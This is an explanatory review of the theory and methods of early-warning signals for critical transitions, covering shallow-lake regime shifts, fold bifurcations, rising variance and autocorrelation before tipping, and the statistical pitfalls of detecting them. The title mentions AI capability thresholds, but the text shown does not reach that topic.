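# Early-warning signals of critical transitions: theory, track record, and whether AI capability thresholds could have them

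## What is a critical transition, and what counts as a warning of one?

A critical transition is a large, abrupt and lasting change that happens when a slowly changing condition makes a system's present state unstable. A tiny final change in the condition can trigger the transition, and reversing that change often fails to restore the old state. Researchers have applied the idea to lakes that turn green, ocean currents that might shut down, epileptic seizures and market crashes.

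Theory predicts that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as a critical transition approaches. An early-warning signal is a statistic, computed from data available before the transition, that should change as the transition nears. Most of the signals in use measure effects of this slowing. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that such signals would be useful because a system may look much the same until shortly before it shifts, and models of complex systems are usually too inaccurate to locate the threshold in advance.

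### The shallow lake

The usual illustration is a shallow lake that receives more and more nutrients, chiefly phosphorus from sewage and farmland. For a long time the water stays clear and plants cover the bottom. Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues (1993), in *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes*, traced this to a feedback between plants and light. Plants hold down the sediment, compete with algae for nutrients, release substances toxic to algae, and shelter tiny algae-eating animals from fish. This keeps the water clear, which lets in the light the plants need. If nutrients keep rising, algae eventually cloud the water enough to shade the plants out. Without plants to hold down the sediment, the water becomes even murkier, which keeps new plants from growing.

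Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication*, used more than thirty years of monitoring to reconstruct how Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, on average 1.5 metres deep, went from clear to murky and back. Stoneworts, large algae that grow like plants on the lake bed, disappeared in the late 1960s, when total phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams to about 1 gram per square metre per year. Phosphorus and algae in the water promptly fell to roughly a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the sediment. Stoneworts returned to the shallowest parts only around 1990, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they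 had disappeared. The whole lake cleared in 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

A ball in a hilly landscape illustrates the theory. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, such as its turbidity. A valley floor is a stable state because the ball rolls back to it after a small push. The basin of attraction of that state is the set of all positions from which the ball would end up there. A hilltop between two valleys is an unstable state, where the ball could balance but the slightest push would send it away. The hilltop marks the border between the two basins.

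The nutrient load is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that drives the system. Changing the load reshapes the landscape under the ball. There is only a clear-water valley at low loads, only a turbid-water valley at high loads, and both in between. As the load rises through this middle range, the clear-water valley gets shallower and the hilltop between the valleys moves closer to the clear-water valley's floor. At a certain load, called the tipping point, the hilltop and that valley floor meet and disappear, and the ball rolls into the turbid-water valley. Mathematicians call this merger of a stable state (the valley floor) and an unstable one (the hilltop) a fold bifurcation, or saddle-node.

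Reducing the load restores the clear valley, but the ball stays in the turbid one until that valley disappears too, at a much lower load. Hysteresis is this difference between the loads at which the two valleys disappear.

A model of a harvested population, which Scheffer and colleagues used in their 2009 review, puts numbers on the picture:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

Here X is the size of the population, the first term is its natural growth, and the second is the catch, which levels off at c, the control parameter, when the population is large. When c is 2, growth and catch balance at three nonzero population sizes, 0.68, 2 and 7.3. A population that starts above 2 settles at 7.3 and one that starts below 2 settles at 0.68, so 2 is the hilltop. Raising c brings the hilltop and the upper state together, until they merge at a size of about 4.8 when c reaches about 2.60. The population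 then collapses to about 0.44. It stays low even if c is reduced to 2, and recovers only once c falls below about 1.79, where the low state disappears in a second fold.

If a lake really has two stable states, a manager can also try to push it from one to the other. Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues describe 14 flooded gravel pits at Great Linford in England, some dug wet and some dug dry. Wet digging left the water full of silt, and decades later those pits were still turbid and bare, while the dry-dug ones were clear and full of plants. In 1987 managers removed part of the fish stock from one of the turbid pits. Large weed beds soon grew where there had been none for 25 years, and the water was still clear when the paper appeared.

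Ecologists dispute how many real lakes work this way. The 1993 paper acknowledged that observations which fit the theory do not prove it, and Ibelings and colleagues say the same of Lake Veluwe. Their caution seems right, because several things besides phosphorus changed there, including the fish stock, winter flushing, nitrogen levels and a string of cold winters. Any of these could make a plot of plants against phosphorus alone follow different paths as phosphorus rose and fell.

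In 2023 Thomas Davidson and colleagues directly challenged the idea that lakes have two alternative stable states. According to the press release on their work, *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), none of the lakes they examined showed a different response to high nutrient concentrations, and two alternative stable states do not appear to occur in reality, "at least for lakes in the temperate zones". Graeber, one of the researchers, said in the same release that manipulating a lake's food web, for instance by adding predatory fish, cannot stabilise it in the long run, and that only lower nutrient inputs can. The evidence against this in the 1993 paper is four well-studied lakes that all stayed clear for at least four or five years after fish removal, which is too short a time to settle the matter. The dispute matters for early warning because a lake with only one stable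 state has no fold to approach, though the lake example still illustrates the mathematics.

### Regime shifts and critical transitions

A regime shift is any large, abrupt and lasting change in the state of a system. A critical transition is a regime shift in which the present state loses its stability as a condition slowly changes. If a town suddenly began pouring ten times as much sewage into a lake and the lake turned green, that would be a regime shift but not necessarily a critical transition, because a lake with only one stable state at each nutrient level would also turn green.

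A state can also lose stability without an abrupt jump to another. This is usually what happens at a transcritical bifurcation, where two states exchange stability. For example, as the death rate slowly rises, a population can shrink smoothly to zero, at which point extinction becomes the stable state. Recovery from disturbances slows near this point too, so a genuine warning signal can precede a gradual change.

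Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, distinguish three routes to an abrupt change:

- The present state loses its stability because the control parameter passes a tipping point, as in the lake with slowly rising nutrients.
- A random push throws the system out of a state that was still stable, as a violent storm might do by tearing out the plants (noise-induced tipping).
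- Conditions change faster than the system can follow, so that it loses track of a state that would have stayed stable under the same change made slowly (rate-induced tipping).

Researchers designed most early-warning signals to detect a gradual loss of stability, and there is little mathematical reason to expect a signal before transitions caused by random pushes in particular. In nature, these causes act together. As the basin of attraction shrinks, smaller pushes can drive the system out of it, so the system often tips some way before the fold. This is one reason why even a correct trend in a signal cannot be used to predict when the transition will happen.

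### What a warning has to do

The recovery rate is the speed at which a small disturbance dies away, and critical slowing down is the fall of that rate towards zero as a tipping point approaches. Researchers can rarely disturb a lake or ocean to measure this, so they look for its effects in natural fluctuations, mainly a rise in variance and in lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each observation and the one before it. "Leading indicator" is a broader term for any measurement that tends to move before the event of interest, for whatever reason. For example, a lake's phosphorus concentration is a leading indicator of turbid water but is not a measure of critical slowing down.

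Any of these is useful as a warning only if it comes early enough before the event for someone to act. The interval between the warning and the event is the lead time, and how much is needed depends on the remedy. In Lake Veluwe, phosphorus fell soon after the authorities cut the load, partly because they also flushed the lake with cleaner water. In many other lakes, the sediment has stored phosphorus for years and keeps releasing it, so a warning one summer ahead would come too late.

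A manager also can't take the threshold from a nearby lake and stay well below it, because the threshold differs between lakes. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* ran simulations with PCLake, a computer model of shallow lakes, and found a lower critical load in lakes that are larger or deeper or that hold their water longer. This is why a signal in the lake's own fluctuations would be valuable.

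A warning sign must also be less common when no transition follows. An alarm that goes off at every lake will precede every collapse, but it is useless for predicting which lakes will collapse. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 clear lakes observed for ten years.

| | Lake turned turbid | Lake stayed clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
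| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 95 warnings not followed by a transition are false positives, and the 10 transitions not preceded by a warning are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of transitions that had a warning, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without a transition that had no warning, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all watched cases in which a transition occurs within the period of interest, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

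Only 40 of the 135 warnings, about 30%, were right, even though both scores look respectable. Uneventful lakes outnumber the others by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real transitions. The same indicator would be right in about 89% of its warnings if half the lakes were going to tip, but in only about 4% if one in 200 were. Judging whether to trust an alarm therefore requires knowing the base rate, meaning the share of lakes that are going to tip, as well as the quality of the indicator.

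Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the indicator level that triggers an alarm. If the indicator is autocorrelation, for example, a low alarm level catches nearly every transition but produces many false positives. Raising the level reduces false positives but misses more transitions. To compare indicators without choosing a level, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible level. The AUC equals the chance that a random case that will tip scores higher on the indicator than a random case that will not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

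For example, two lakes that will tip might have autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.6, and three that won't tip might have 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Pairing each lake that will tip with each one that won't gives six pairs. The lake that will tip has the higher autocorrelation in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparisons but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in practice.

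A study that looks only at systems known to have tipped can estimate a warning signal's sensitivity but not its specificity, however many cases it collects, because specificity is measured on systems that did not tip.

### A short history

Christian Wissel proposed a way to predict ecological collapse at a meeting of German ecologists in 1980. In the published paper, *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), Wissel (1981) imagined a power station warming a river and asked how one might find the temperature at which a species collapses without reaching it. He proposed measuring how long the system takes to return to equilibrium at several safe temperatures and extrapolating from the results. Later authors usually cite his 1984 paper in English, which presented the lengthening of return times near a threshold as a universal law. Interest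 grew rapidly some twenty years later. In 2004 Held and Kleinen showed that autocorrelation rises near a bifurcation in a model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, applied the method to records of the distant past and found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes they analysed. All eight records ended in a shift, so the result concerns only sensitivity. The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues brought this work together and popularised the terms "early-warning signals" and "critical transitions" well beyond ecology and climate science. When Dakos and colleagues searched the literature from 2004 to early 2023, they found 229 papers that had tried such signals on real data. Ecology accounted for 43.6% of them, health for 22.6%, climate for 14.6%,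 the social sciences for 12% and the physical sciences for 7.6%.

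## Why should a system slow down before it tips?

A ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow valley than in a steep one, and a valley that is about to disappear is nearly flat at the bottom. A short calculation makes this precise and shows why variance and autocorrelation should rise.

### The recovery rate falls to zero

Suppose the state x changes at a rate that depends on x itself and on the control parameter p:

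dx/dt = f(x, p)

At a stable state x*, f is zero. Slightly above x* it is negative and slightly below x* it is positive, so the system moves back from either side. A graph of f against x therefore slopes downward where it crosses zero at x*. Let λ be that slope, a negative number, and let y = x − x* be a small deviation. Close to x*, a straight line with slope λ is a good approximation to the curve, so

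dy/dt = λy, which gives y(t) = y(0) exp(λt)

Mathematicians call this step linearisation. The deviation shrinks exponentially at a recovery rate of |λ|, so about 37% of it is left after a time of 1/|λ|.

At an unstable state, the graph slopes upward where it crosses zero, because the system moves away from that state on both sides. As the system approaches a fold, a downward crossing and an upward crossing move together until they merge at the fold, where the graph is flat and touches zero without crossing it. So λ has to rise to zero at the fold, whatever the system is made of.

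The harvested population from the 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues behaves this way. At a catch level c of 2, its upper state has a recovery rate of 0.47, so a small disturbance halves in about 1.5 time units. At c = 2.5, the rate is 0.19 and halving takes about 3.6 time units. The rate is zero at the fold.

### What the slowing does to fluctuations

Real systems receive random pushes all the time. The simplest model of these is white noise, in which each push is independent of all earlier ones. If σ is the strength of the noise, the pushes add σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time. Recovery meanwhile removes variance at a rate of 2|λ| times its current value (the 2 appears because variance is a squared quantity). The two balance when

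variance = σ²/(2|λ|)

The autocorrelation follows from the exponential decay. If observations are Δt apart, a fraction exp(λΔt) of any deviation is still there at the next observation, and the pushes that arrived in between have nothing to do with it. So

autocorrelation = exp(λΔt)

As λ rises to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. The noise strength σ affects only the variance, so stormier weather would raise the variance of a lake's turbidity even if the lake had lost no stability. Dakos and colleagues note that researchers often report variance alongside autocorrelation for this reason.

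The simplest equation with a fold is dx/dt = μ − x². For positive μ it has a stable state at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ, and they merge when μ reaches zero. The slope at the stable state is λ = −2√μ. The table uses σ = 0.1 and Δt = 1.

| μ | Stable state | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
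| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.0125 |

Because of the square root, the warning comes late. When μ has moved three quarters of the way from 1 to the fold, the variance has only doubled. It then grows by another factor of two and a half over most of the remaining quarter.

The signal also depends on the spacing of the observations. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, point out that with very short spacing, neighbouring observations are highly correlated even far from a bifurcation, while long spacing delays the signal. In the example above, a spacing of 0.1 gives autocorrelations of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.96, which leaves little room for a visible rise. A spacing of 5 gives 0.00, 0.01 and 0.14.

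### A smooth transition slows down as well

The equation dx/dt = μx − x² has a transcritical bifurcation at μ = 0. Here x could represent a population whose births exceed its deaths by a margin μ. For positive μ, the stable state is x = μ and λ = −μ, so the recovery rate shrinks in proportion to the distance from the bifurcation. If the noise is weak enough for the formula to hold, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 at μ = 1 to 0.78 at μ = 0.25 and 0.96 at μ = 0.04.

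The formulas that link λ to variance and autocorrelation are the same for both bifurcations, so neither indicator can be used to tell whether a jump or a smooth change lies ahead. In theory, the pace of the increase does differ. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (Kuehn, Lux and Neamţu, 2021) gives the variance as growing like 1/√distance near a fold and like 1/distance near a transcritical bifurcation. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) fits a curve based on growth laws of this kind to the variance, then estimates where the bifurcation lies by extrapolating to the point where the variance would become infinite.

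The average state is often a better guide to a transcritical bifurcation than fluctuations are, because population counts show the decline directly. Before a fold, the average may also drift, but it is still far from the new state when the system tips, and the harvested population's size just before collapse doesn't reveal that collapse is near.

### What the derivation assumes

The formulas need four conditions:

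- The system stays close to one stable state.
- The control parameter drifts slowly compared with the system's recovery.
- The noise is small, constant in strength and uncorrelated in time.
- The observed variable moves in the direction that is losing stability.

The second condition always fails eventually, because recovery takes longer as the time left gets shorter. Suppose μ in the fold example falls by 0.001 per time unit. At μ = 1, the fold is 1,000 time units away and the recovery time 1/|λ| is 0.5. At μ = 0.04 the figures are 40 and 2.5, and at μ = 0.01 they are 10 and 5. By then the system no longer has time to settle into the fluctuations that the formulas describe. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in rate-induced tipping there is no nearby stable state left to linearise around.

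Noise that is small at first may become large relative to the basin. In the fold example the hilltop is 40 standard deviations from the stable state at μ = 1 but only 3.6 at μ = 0.04, close enough for a run of pushes to carry the system over it. The noise may also change in strength. Bury and colleagues simulated a harvested fish-like population in which the random pushes scale with the population's size. As harvesting reduced the population, the pushes weakened, which offset the effect of slower recovery on the variance. Across 100 simulations the variance showed no consistent trend before the fold and had an AUC of only 0.53, although lag-1 autocorrelation did rise.

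Variance can be meaningless as an indicator when the noise includes frequent extreme shocks. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) shows that the variance may then have no finite value, so an apparent rise in a sample can merely reflect a few large shocks.

### When other stable directions hide the signal

Most real systems have many variables, and a fold usually destabilises them in only one direction, which may combine several variables. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) worked out what happens when a measurement also picks up other variation. For example, a turbidity meter in a lake might record both the algae, which are close to tipping, and mud stirred up by the wind.

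In their model, one component follows the fold equation and the other fluctuates around a stable state with a constant recovery rate β. The variance of the measurement is the sum of two terms:

σ_X²/(4√μ) + σ_Y²/(2β)

Here σ_X and σ_Y are the noise strengths of the two components as they enter the measurement. The first term grows without limit as μ falls to zero, so the signal always appears eventually. The second term stays constant, and if it is large, it hides the growth of the first until μ is very close to zero.

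Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen illustrate this with an alarm that goes off when the variance is 50% above its value at μ = 0.5. With β = 1, their formula puts the alarm at μ = 0.22 when only the tipping component is measured. The alarm comes at μ = 0.10 with equal noise from the stable component, and at about μ = 0.0001 with ten times as much. In practice, a random push would have tipped the system long before it reached 0.0001. Masking also makes the danger look smaller than it is. With equal noise, an analyst who attributed the whole 50% rise to the tipping component would place the system at 0.22 when it was already at 0.10.

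Whether a warning signal appears can depend on where random disturbances enter the system, as well as on which variable someone measures. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) simulated predators that eat adult prey but not juveniles, and slowly raised the predators' death rate to a fold at about 0.553, where the predator population collapses. The direction that loses stability there is almost entirely a change in the number of juveniles. Random variation in the juveniles' death rate produced a clear signal in the juveniles and none in the predators. Random variation in the adults' death rate, or identical variation in all three death rates, produced no signal in any of the populations.

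Negahbani, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, objected that the predators' variance does rise, and that the adults shouldn't be expected to give a warning because they don't jump at this fold. But they saw the predators' signal only after making the noise thousands of times weaker and moving extremely close to the fold. Their result supports the mathematical claim about folds, but it is of little use to someone counting predators in a real fishery. Even with such weak noise, they too found no rise in any population when only the adults were disturbed.

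### When the system has inertia

The basic derivation treats the system as if it had no momentum, like a ball rolling through honey. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen added inertia to the fold model, so a disturbed system can swing back and forth around its stable state before it settles. Close to the tipping point, the swinging stops and the return becomes slow and direct.

The variance of the position still grows without limit and its autocorrelation still approaches 1, but the variance of the velocity stays constant all the way to the tipping point and its autocorrelation does not approach 1. Someone who records how fast something is changing could therefore miss a loss of stability that they would see by recording its level.

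How much the position's autocorrelation rises depends on the damping, the friction that makes the swings die away. With heavy damping, the autocorrelation is near 1 from the start, so a further rise is hard to detect. In the cases Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen plot, autocorrelation is higher with inertia than without it and rises faster near the tipping point, which they say makes slowing easier to detect. That advantage depends on how far apart the observations are. With a damping of 0.5 and a restoring strength of 2, their formula gives an autocorrelation of 0.28 at a spacing of 1 but −0.53 at a spacing of 2, because by then the system has swung to the other side.

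### When the noise has a memory

Weather, nutrient levels and market sentiment persist from one observation to the next, so the random pushes on a real system are rarely independent. The usual model for them is red noise, in which the correlation between pushes decays exponentially over time at a rate β. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that variance and autocorrelation still rise as the system approaches the fold, but along different curves than under white noise. In the fold example with β = 0.5 and a spacing of 1, their formula gives autocorrelations of 0.76, 0.85 and 0.93, compared with 0.14, 0.37 and 0.67 for white noise. Variance grows about fourteenfold over the same range, compared with fivefold for white noise. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen nevertheless suspect that detection is easier with white noise, because strongly correlated data contain less independent information, so establishing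 a trend takes a longer record.

Red noise can also produce a false alarm. *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise* (Morr and Boers, 2023) showed that the system's recovery rate and the noise's rate of fading are interchangeable in both formulas. If the recovery rate stayed at 0.5 while the noise's rate of fading fell from 2 to 0.4, the autocorrelation would go from 0.76 to 0.93, the same rise as before the fold, and the relative growth in variance would also match. Neither indicator can distinguish these two cases, so an analyst needs more information, such as the autocorrelation at several spacings and reason to believe that the noise fades faster than the system recovers.

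Kuehn and colleagues studied noise with a different kind of memory, in which pushes tend to cancel out over time. They found that the variance then rises only to a finite ceiling, because a system near its tipping point responds most to slow, sustained pushing, and this noise contains very little of it. They also considered noise with very long memory, which makes the variance near a fold grow almost as steeply as it would near a transcritical bifurcation under white noise. An analyst who assumed white noise could therefore mistake an approaching jump for a smooth change. In Masuda's simulations, correlated noise made estimates of a bifurcation's location much less accurate, though the chance of detecting its approach remained high.

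Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a missing signal is not evidence that a system is far from tipping. This follows from their masking result alone, because the variance can stay almost flat for nearly the whole approach to the tipping point.

### Why other statistics should change too

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It comes from the nonlinear part of f, which linearisation drops. In the fold example at μ = 1, a deviation of 0.1 towards the hilltop meets a restoring pull of 0.19, and an equal deviation the other way meets 0.21, so the fluctuations are nearly symmetrical. At μ = 0.04 the pulls are 0.03 and 0.05. The system now stays longer on the side nearer the hilltop, and its distribution grows a longer tail in that direction. Skewness can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the alternative state lies above or below the current one.

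Flickering means the system enters the other basin and comes back, perhaps several times, before it stays there. It requires stronger noise than the basic theory allows, and it becomes more likely as the edge of the basin moves closer to the system's state. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* describes an experiment that tracked this edge in cells with an engineered genetic switch. As the dose of a chemical rose from 2 to 8 nanograms per millilitre, the edge moved towards the cells' stable state, while the average state of the cells that had not switched stayed about the same. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, expect flickering to raise the variance and the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur.

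Slowing also shifts fluctuations towards lower frequencies, because a system that recovers slowly can't correct a slow push before its effect builds up. Bury and colleagues calculate that the strongest slow fluctuations grow as 1/λ², while the total variance grows as 1/|λ|. From the first row of the fold table to the last, the strongest slow fluctuations therefore grow 25-fold and the total variance fivefold.

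Neighbouring places that exchange something, such as water, seeds or heat, become more alike, while local recovery removes disturbances before they can spread. When local recovery weakens, disturbances have longer to spread, so spatial correlation rises. For two identical patches that receive independent white noise and exchange material at a rate d, the correlation is d/(|λ| + d). With d = 0.5, the recovery rates in the fold table give correlations of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.56. Maps from several dates might therefore reveal the slowing even if nobody has sampled any one place often enough to calculate its autocorrelation.

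## How is a warning calculated from data?

Analysts usually start with a single series of observations, such as a lake's daily turbidity, and no direct knowledge of its recovery rate. In their 2012 guide to the methods, Dakos and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the part of the record before any transition and make sure the observations are evenly spaced, with no gaps.
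2. Remove the long-term trend and any seasonal cycle, usually by subtracting a smoothed copy of the record. Keep the remainder, called the residuals.
3. Place a window over the first stretch of residuals, often half the length of the record, and calculate the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation inside it. Move the window forward by one observation and repeat until it reaches the end.
4. Measure how steadily each indicator rises from window to window, using Kendall's tau.
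5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other window lengths and other amounts of smoothing.
6. Generate many surrogates, which are random series that fluctuate like the residuals but have no transition ahead. Run steps 3 and 4 on each. The p-value is the share of surrogates whose tau is at least as high as the real one.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of windows in which the later window has the higher value, minus the number in which it has the lower value, divided by the total number of pairs. If five successive windows have autocorrelations of 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.66, the later value is higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Tau ranges from −1 for an indicator that always falls to 1 for one that always rises.

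Tau measures how steady a rise is, not how large. An autocorrelation that rose from 0.500 to 0.501 without dipping would have a tau of 1. The slope of a fitted line reflects size, but a few large jumps can distort it, as *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (2023) points out.

### A simulated record from start to finish

Dakos and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated data because few real records contain a transition, and those transitions are rarely known to be critical. They used the harvested population described earlier, raising the catch level c steadily from 1 to 2.68 over 1,000 time steps. The population collapsed at about step 970, so they kept 970 observations. They smoothed these with a bandwidth (the width of the stretch averaged to get each smoothed value) of 10% of the record, and used a window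 of 485 observations.

The autocorrelation rose almost in a straight line, with a tau of 0.944, meaning the later window had the higher value in about 97% of pairs. At most one in 1,000 surrogates had as strong a trend. The standard deviation rose too, but 7.3% of surrogates matched its trend, so it would miss the usual 5% cut-off, even though the record is long, complete and known to end in a collapse. Skewness fell, as it should before a drop to a lower state, with a tau of −0.475, but it fell even more steadily in about a fifth of the surrogates.

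### Why overlapping windows exaggerate the evidence

Neighbouring windows in this record share 484 of their 485 observations. There are 486 windows, but at most two can be chosen without overlap. One unusual run of observations therefore affects hundreds of windows in a row, and the indicator can drift in one direction for a long time by chance.

The textbook significance test for tau ignores the overlap between windows. For 486 independent values, tau would fall between about −0.06 and 0.06 by chance in 95% of cases, so the skewness result of −0.475 would look highly significant. The surrogates give a fairer comparison because their windows overlap in the same way, and compared with them the result is unremarkable.

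The answer still depends on how the analyst makes the surrogates. Dakos and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the residuals and simulated new series from it. A common alternative is to split the residuals into waves of different frequencies, keep the strength of each wave and shuffle their timing. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, warn that this shuffling may be unsuitable when the record has gaps. Even a very low p-value is only evidence against a process with constant properties. If the noise acquired a longer memory, as in Morr and Boers's example, the record could pass the same test with no loss of stability.

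### How the choices change the answer

Too much smoothing in step 2 leaves part of the trend in the residuals, which inflates both indicators. With too little, the smoothed copy follows the record so closely that subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. In the simulated record, small bandwidths turned the trend in standard deviation negative. The autocorrelation rose with every combination of bandwidth and window length that Dakos and colleagues tried, with windows from 25% to 75% of the record. An analyst who reported only the combination with the highest tau would overstate the evidence unless they ran the same search on the surrogates.

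A long window gives steadier estimates. If the true autocorrelation is 0.8, an estimate from 50 observations has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for 485 observations. But a long window mixes old conditions with recent ones and leaves less of the record for detecting a trend.

Dakos and colleagues advise a sampling interval shorter than the system's slowest recovery time, but many monitoring programmes space their samples widely to avoid autocorrelation. Filling gaps by interpolation is risky because it makes neighbouring values artificially alike. If gaps become more frequent over the record, interpolation alone could make autocorrelation rise. Leaving the gaps causes a smaller problem. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) explains that one missing value removes two data points from the autocorrelation calculation but only one from the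 variance calculation, so the two indicators are calculated from slightly different data.

Dakos and colleagues also benefited from hindsight, because they knew when the collapse came and ended their record there. c had already passed the fold at about step 956, so roughly the last 14 observations came after the tipping point. Someone watching in real time would not know where to stop, and would have to smooth the newest observations without later data. They would also repeat the test whenever new data arrived. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over many years is well above 5%.

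### When the instrument changes

Long satellite records usually combine several instruments. Suppose a forest's greenness has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and each satellite adds independent measurement noise with a variance of 0.5. With one satellite, the measured variance is 1.5 and the measured autocorrelation is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. If the data provider later averages five such satellites, the noise variance falls to 0.1. The measured variance then drops to 1.1 and the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.73, although the forest has not changed.

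Smith, Zotta and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (2023). They simulated vegetation with constant stability and added noise that imitated the noise of the five satellites used for a real dataset covering 1987–2017. The typical autocorrelation and variance across many simulated series moved in opposite directions, and their curves resembled the global curves from the real data. In most individual grid cells of the real data, however, the two indicators moved together, which suggests that real changes in the vegetation outweighed the effect of changing instruments there.

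Slowing should raise both indicators, so Smith and colleagues treat movement in opposite directions as a rough sign of this bias. This sign isn't conclusive, because in Bury, Bauch and Anand's fish simulation the variance had no consistent trend even though the slowing was real. Smith and colleagues recommend using records from a single instrument where they exist. For a region whose parts behave alike, they advise averaging the raw series before calculating the indicators, because averaging the indicators magnifies the bias.

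### Measuring recovery directly

Variance and autocorrelation need all this processing because they are indirect signs of slow recovery. Recovery can also be measured directly, as Wissel originally proposed, by disturbing the system and timing its return. If a lake's algae are 10 units above normal after a small dose of nutrients and 5 units above normal three days later, the recovery rate is ln(2)/3, or about 0.23 per day. Repeating the test as conditions change shows whether the rate is falling.

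Testing a system by disturbing it doesn't require any assumption about the strength of the natural noise, but nobody can carry out such a test on an ocean current. Where a test is possible, the disturbance must be large enough to stand out from the noise, yet small enough for the linear approximation to hold and for the system to stay in its basin, which becomes harder to guarantee as the basin shrinks.

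### Using space in place of time

Observations of many similar places at one time can replace a long record of one place. The indicator is then the variance across those places, which needs no window. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) used a model with a fold to work out when each approach is reliable. They moved the system towards the fold, either slowly or quickly, stopped before reaching it, and compared the results with runs in which conditions stayed constant. They calculated each AUC from 5,000 simulated series of each kind.

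The outcome depended on two ratios. The first, ε, is the system's response time divided by the time over which conditions change. The second is the correlation length (the distance over which places fluctuate together) as a fraction of the whole area.

| | Temporal signals | Spatial signals |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Skilful if ε is below about 0.1 | Some skill up to an ε of about 1 |
| Correlation length | Makes no difference | Must be shorter than the whole area |
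| Window | Needed; a poor choice can lower the limit on ε to below 0.01 | Not needed |

Temporal signals reach their limit when runs are too short to measure a recovery time, let alone a change in it. At an ε of 0.1, a run lasts only about 12 of the system's initial recovery times, and at an ε of 1 it lasts little more than one. Spatial signals fail when the correlation length approaches the size of the area, because all the places then move together and amount to a single observation.

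Clarke and colleagues also moved the system away from the fold, so that any warning would be a false positive. Spatial signals produced fewer of them than temporal signals did, especially at high ε.

These limits are discouraging for climate applications. Clarke and colleagues assume that conditions change over 50 years and give rough values of ε for six parts of the climate system, including 1–4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20–300 for the Greenland ice sheet. Only the range for convection in a polar ocean gyre extends as low as 0.1. Spatial signals may still suit forests, which have fairly short correlation lengths, but ocean currents are much more coherent. The temporal results are also a best case, because Clarke and colleagues chose the window that worked best for each ε, which an analyst with one real record can't do.

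Their model assumes that all places are alike. In *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, Masuda (2026) considers networks of places that differ, such as connected lakes of different depths. The expected variance across such a network is the sum of two parts, one from permanent differences between the lakes and one from their fluctuations. Near the tipping point, only the part from fluctuations can grow without limit, while the part from permanent differences may rise or fall. Subtracting each lake's baseline, measured far from the tipping point, makes variance a better warning signal. It helps much less with skewness and spatial correlation, which Masuda finds do not change in the same direction on all such networks.

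### Fitting a model

An analyst can fit two models to the whole record instead of tracking an indicator. One model has a constant recovery rate and the other lets the rate change, and the analyst tests whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain. Dakos and colleagues found strong support for a changing rate in their simulated population (p < 0.0001), but the estimated trend depended on how many previous values the model used. Tau for the estimated slowing was 0.736 when each value depended only on the one before, but only 0.164 when it depended on the previous three, even though the three-value version fitted the data almost as well.

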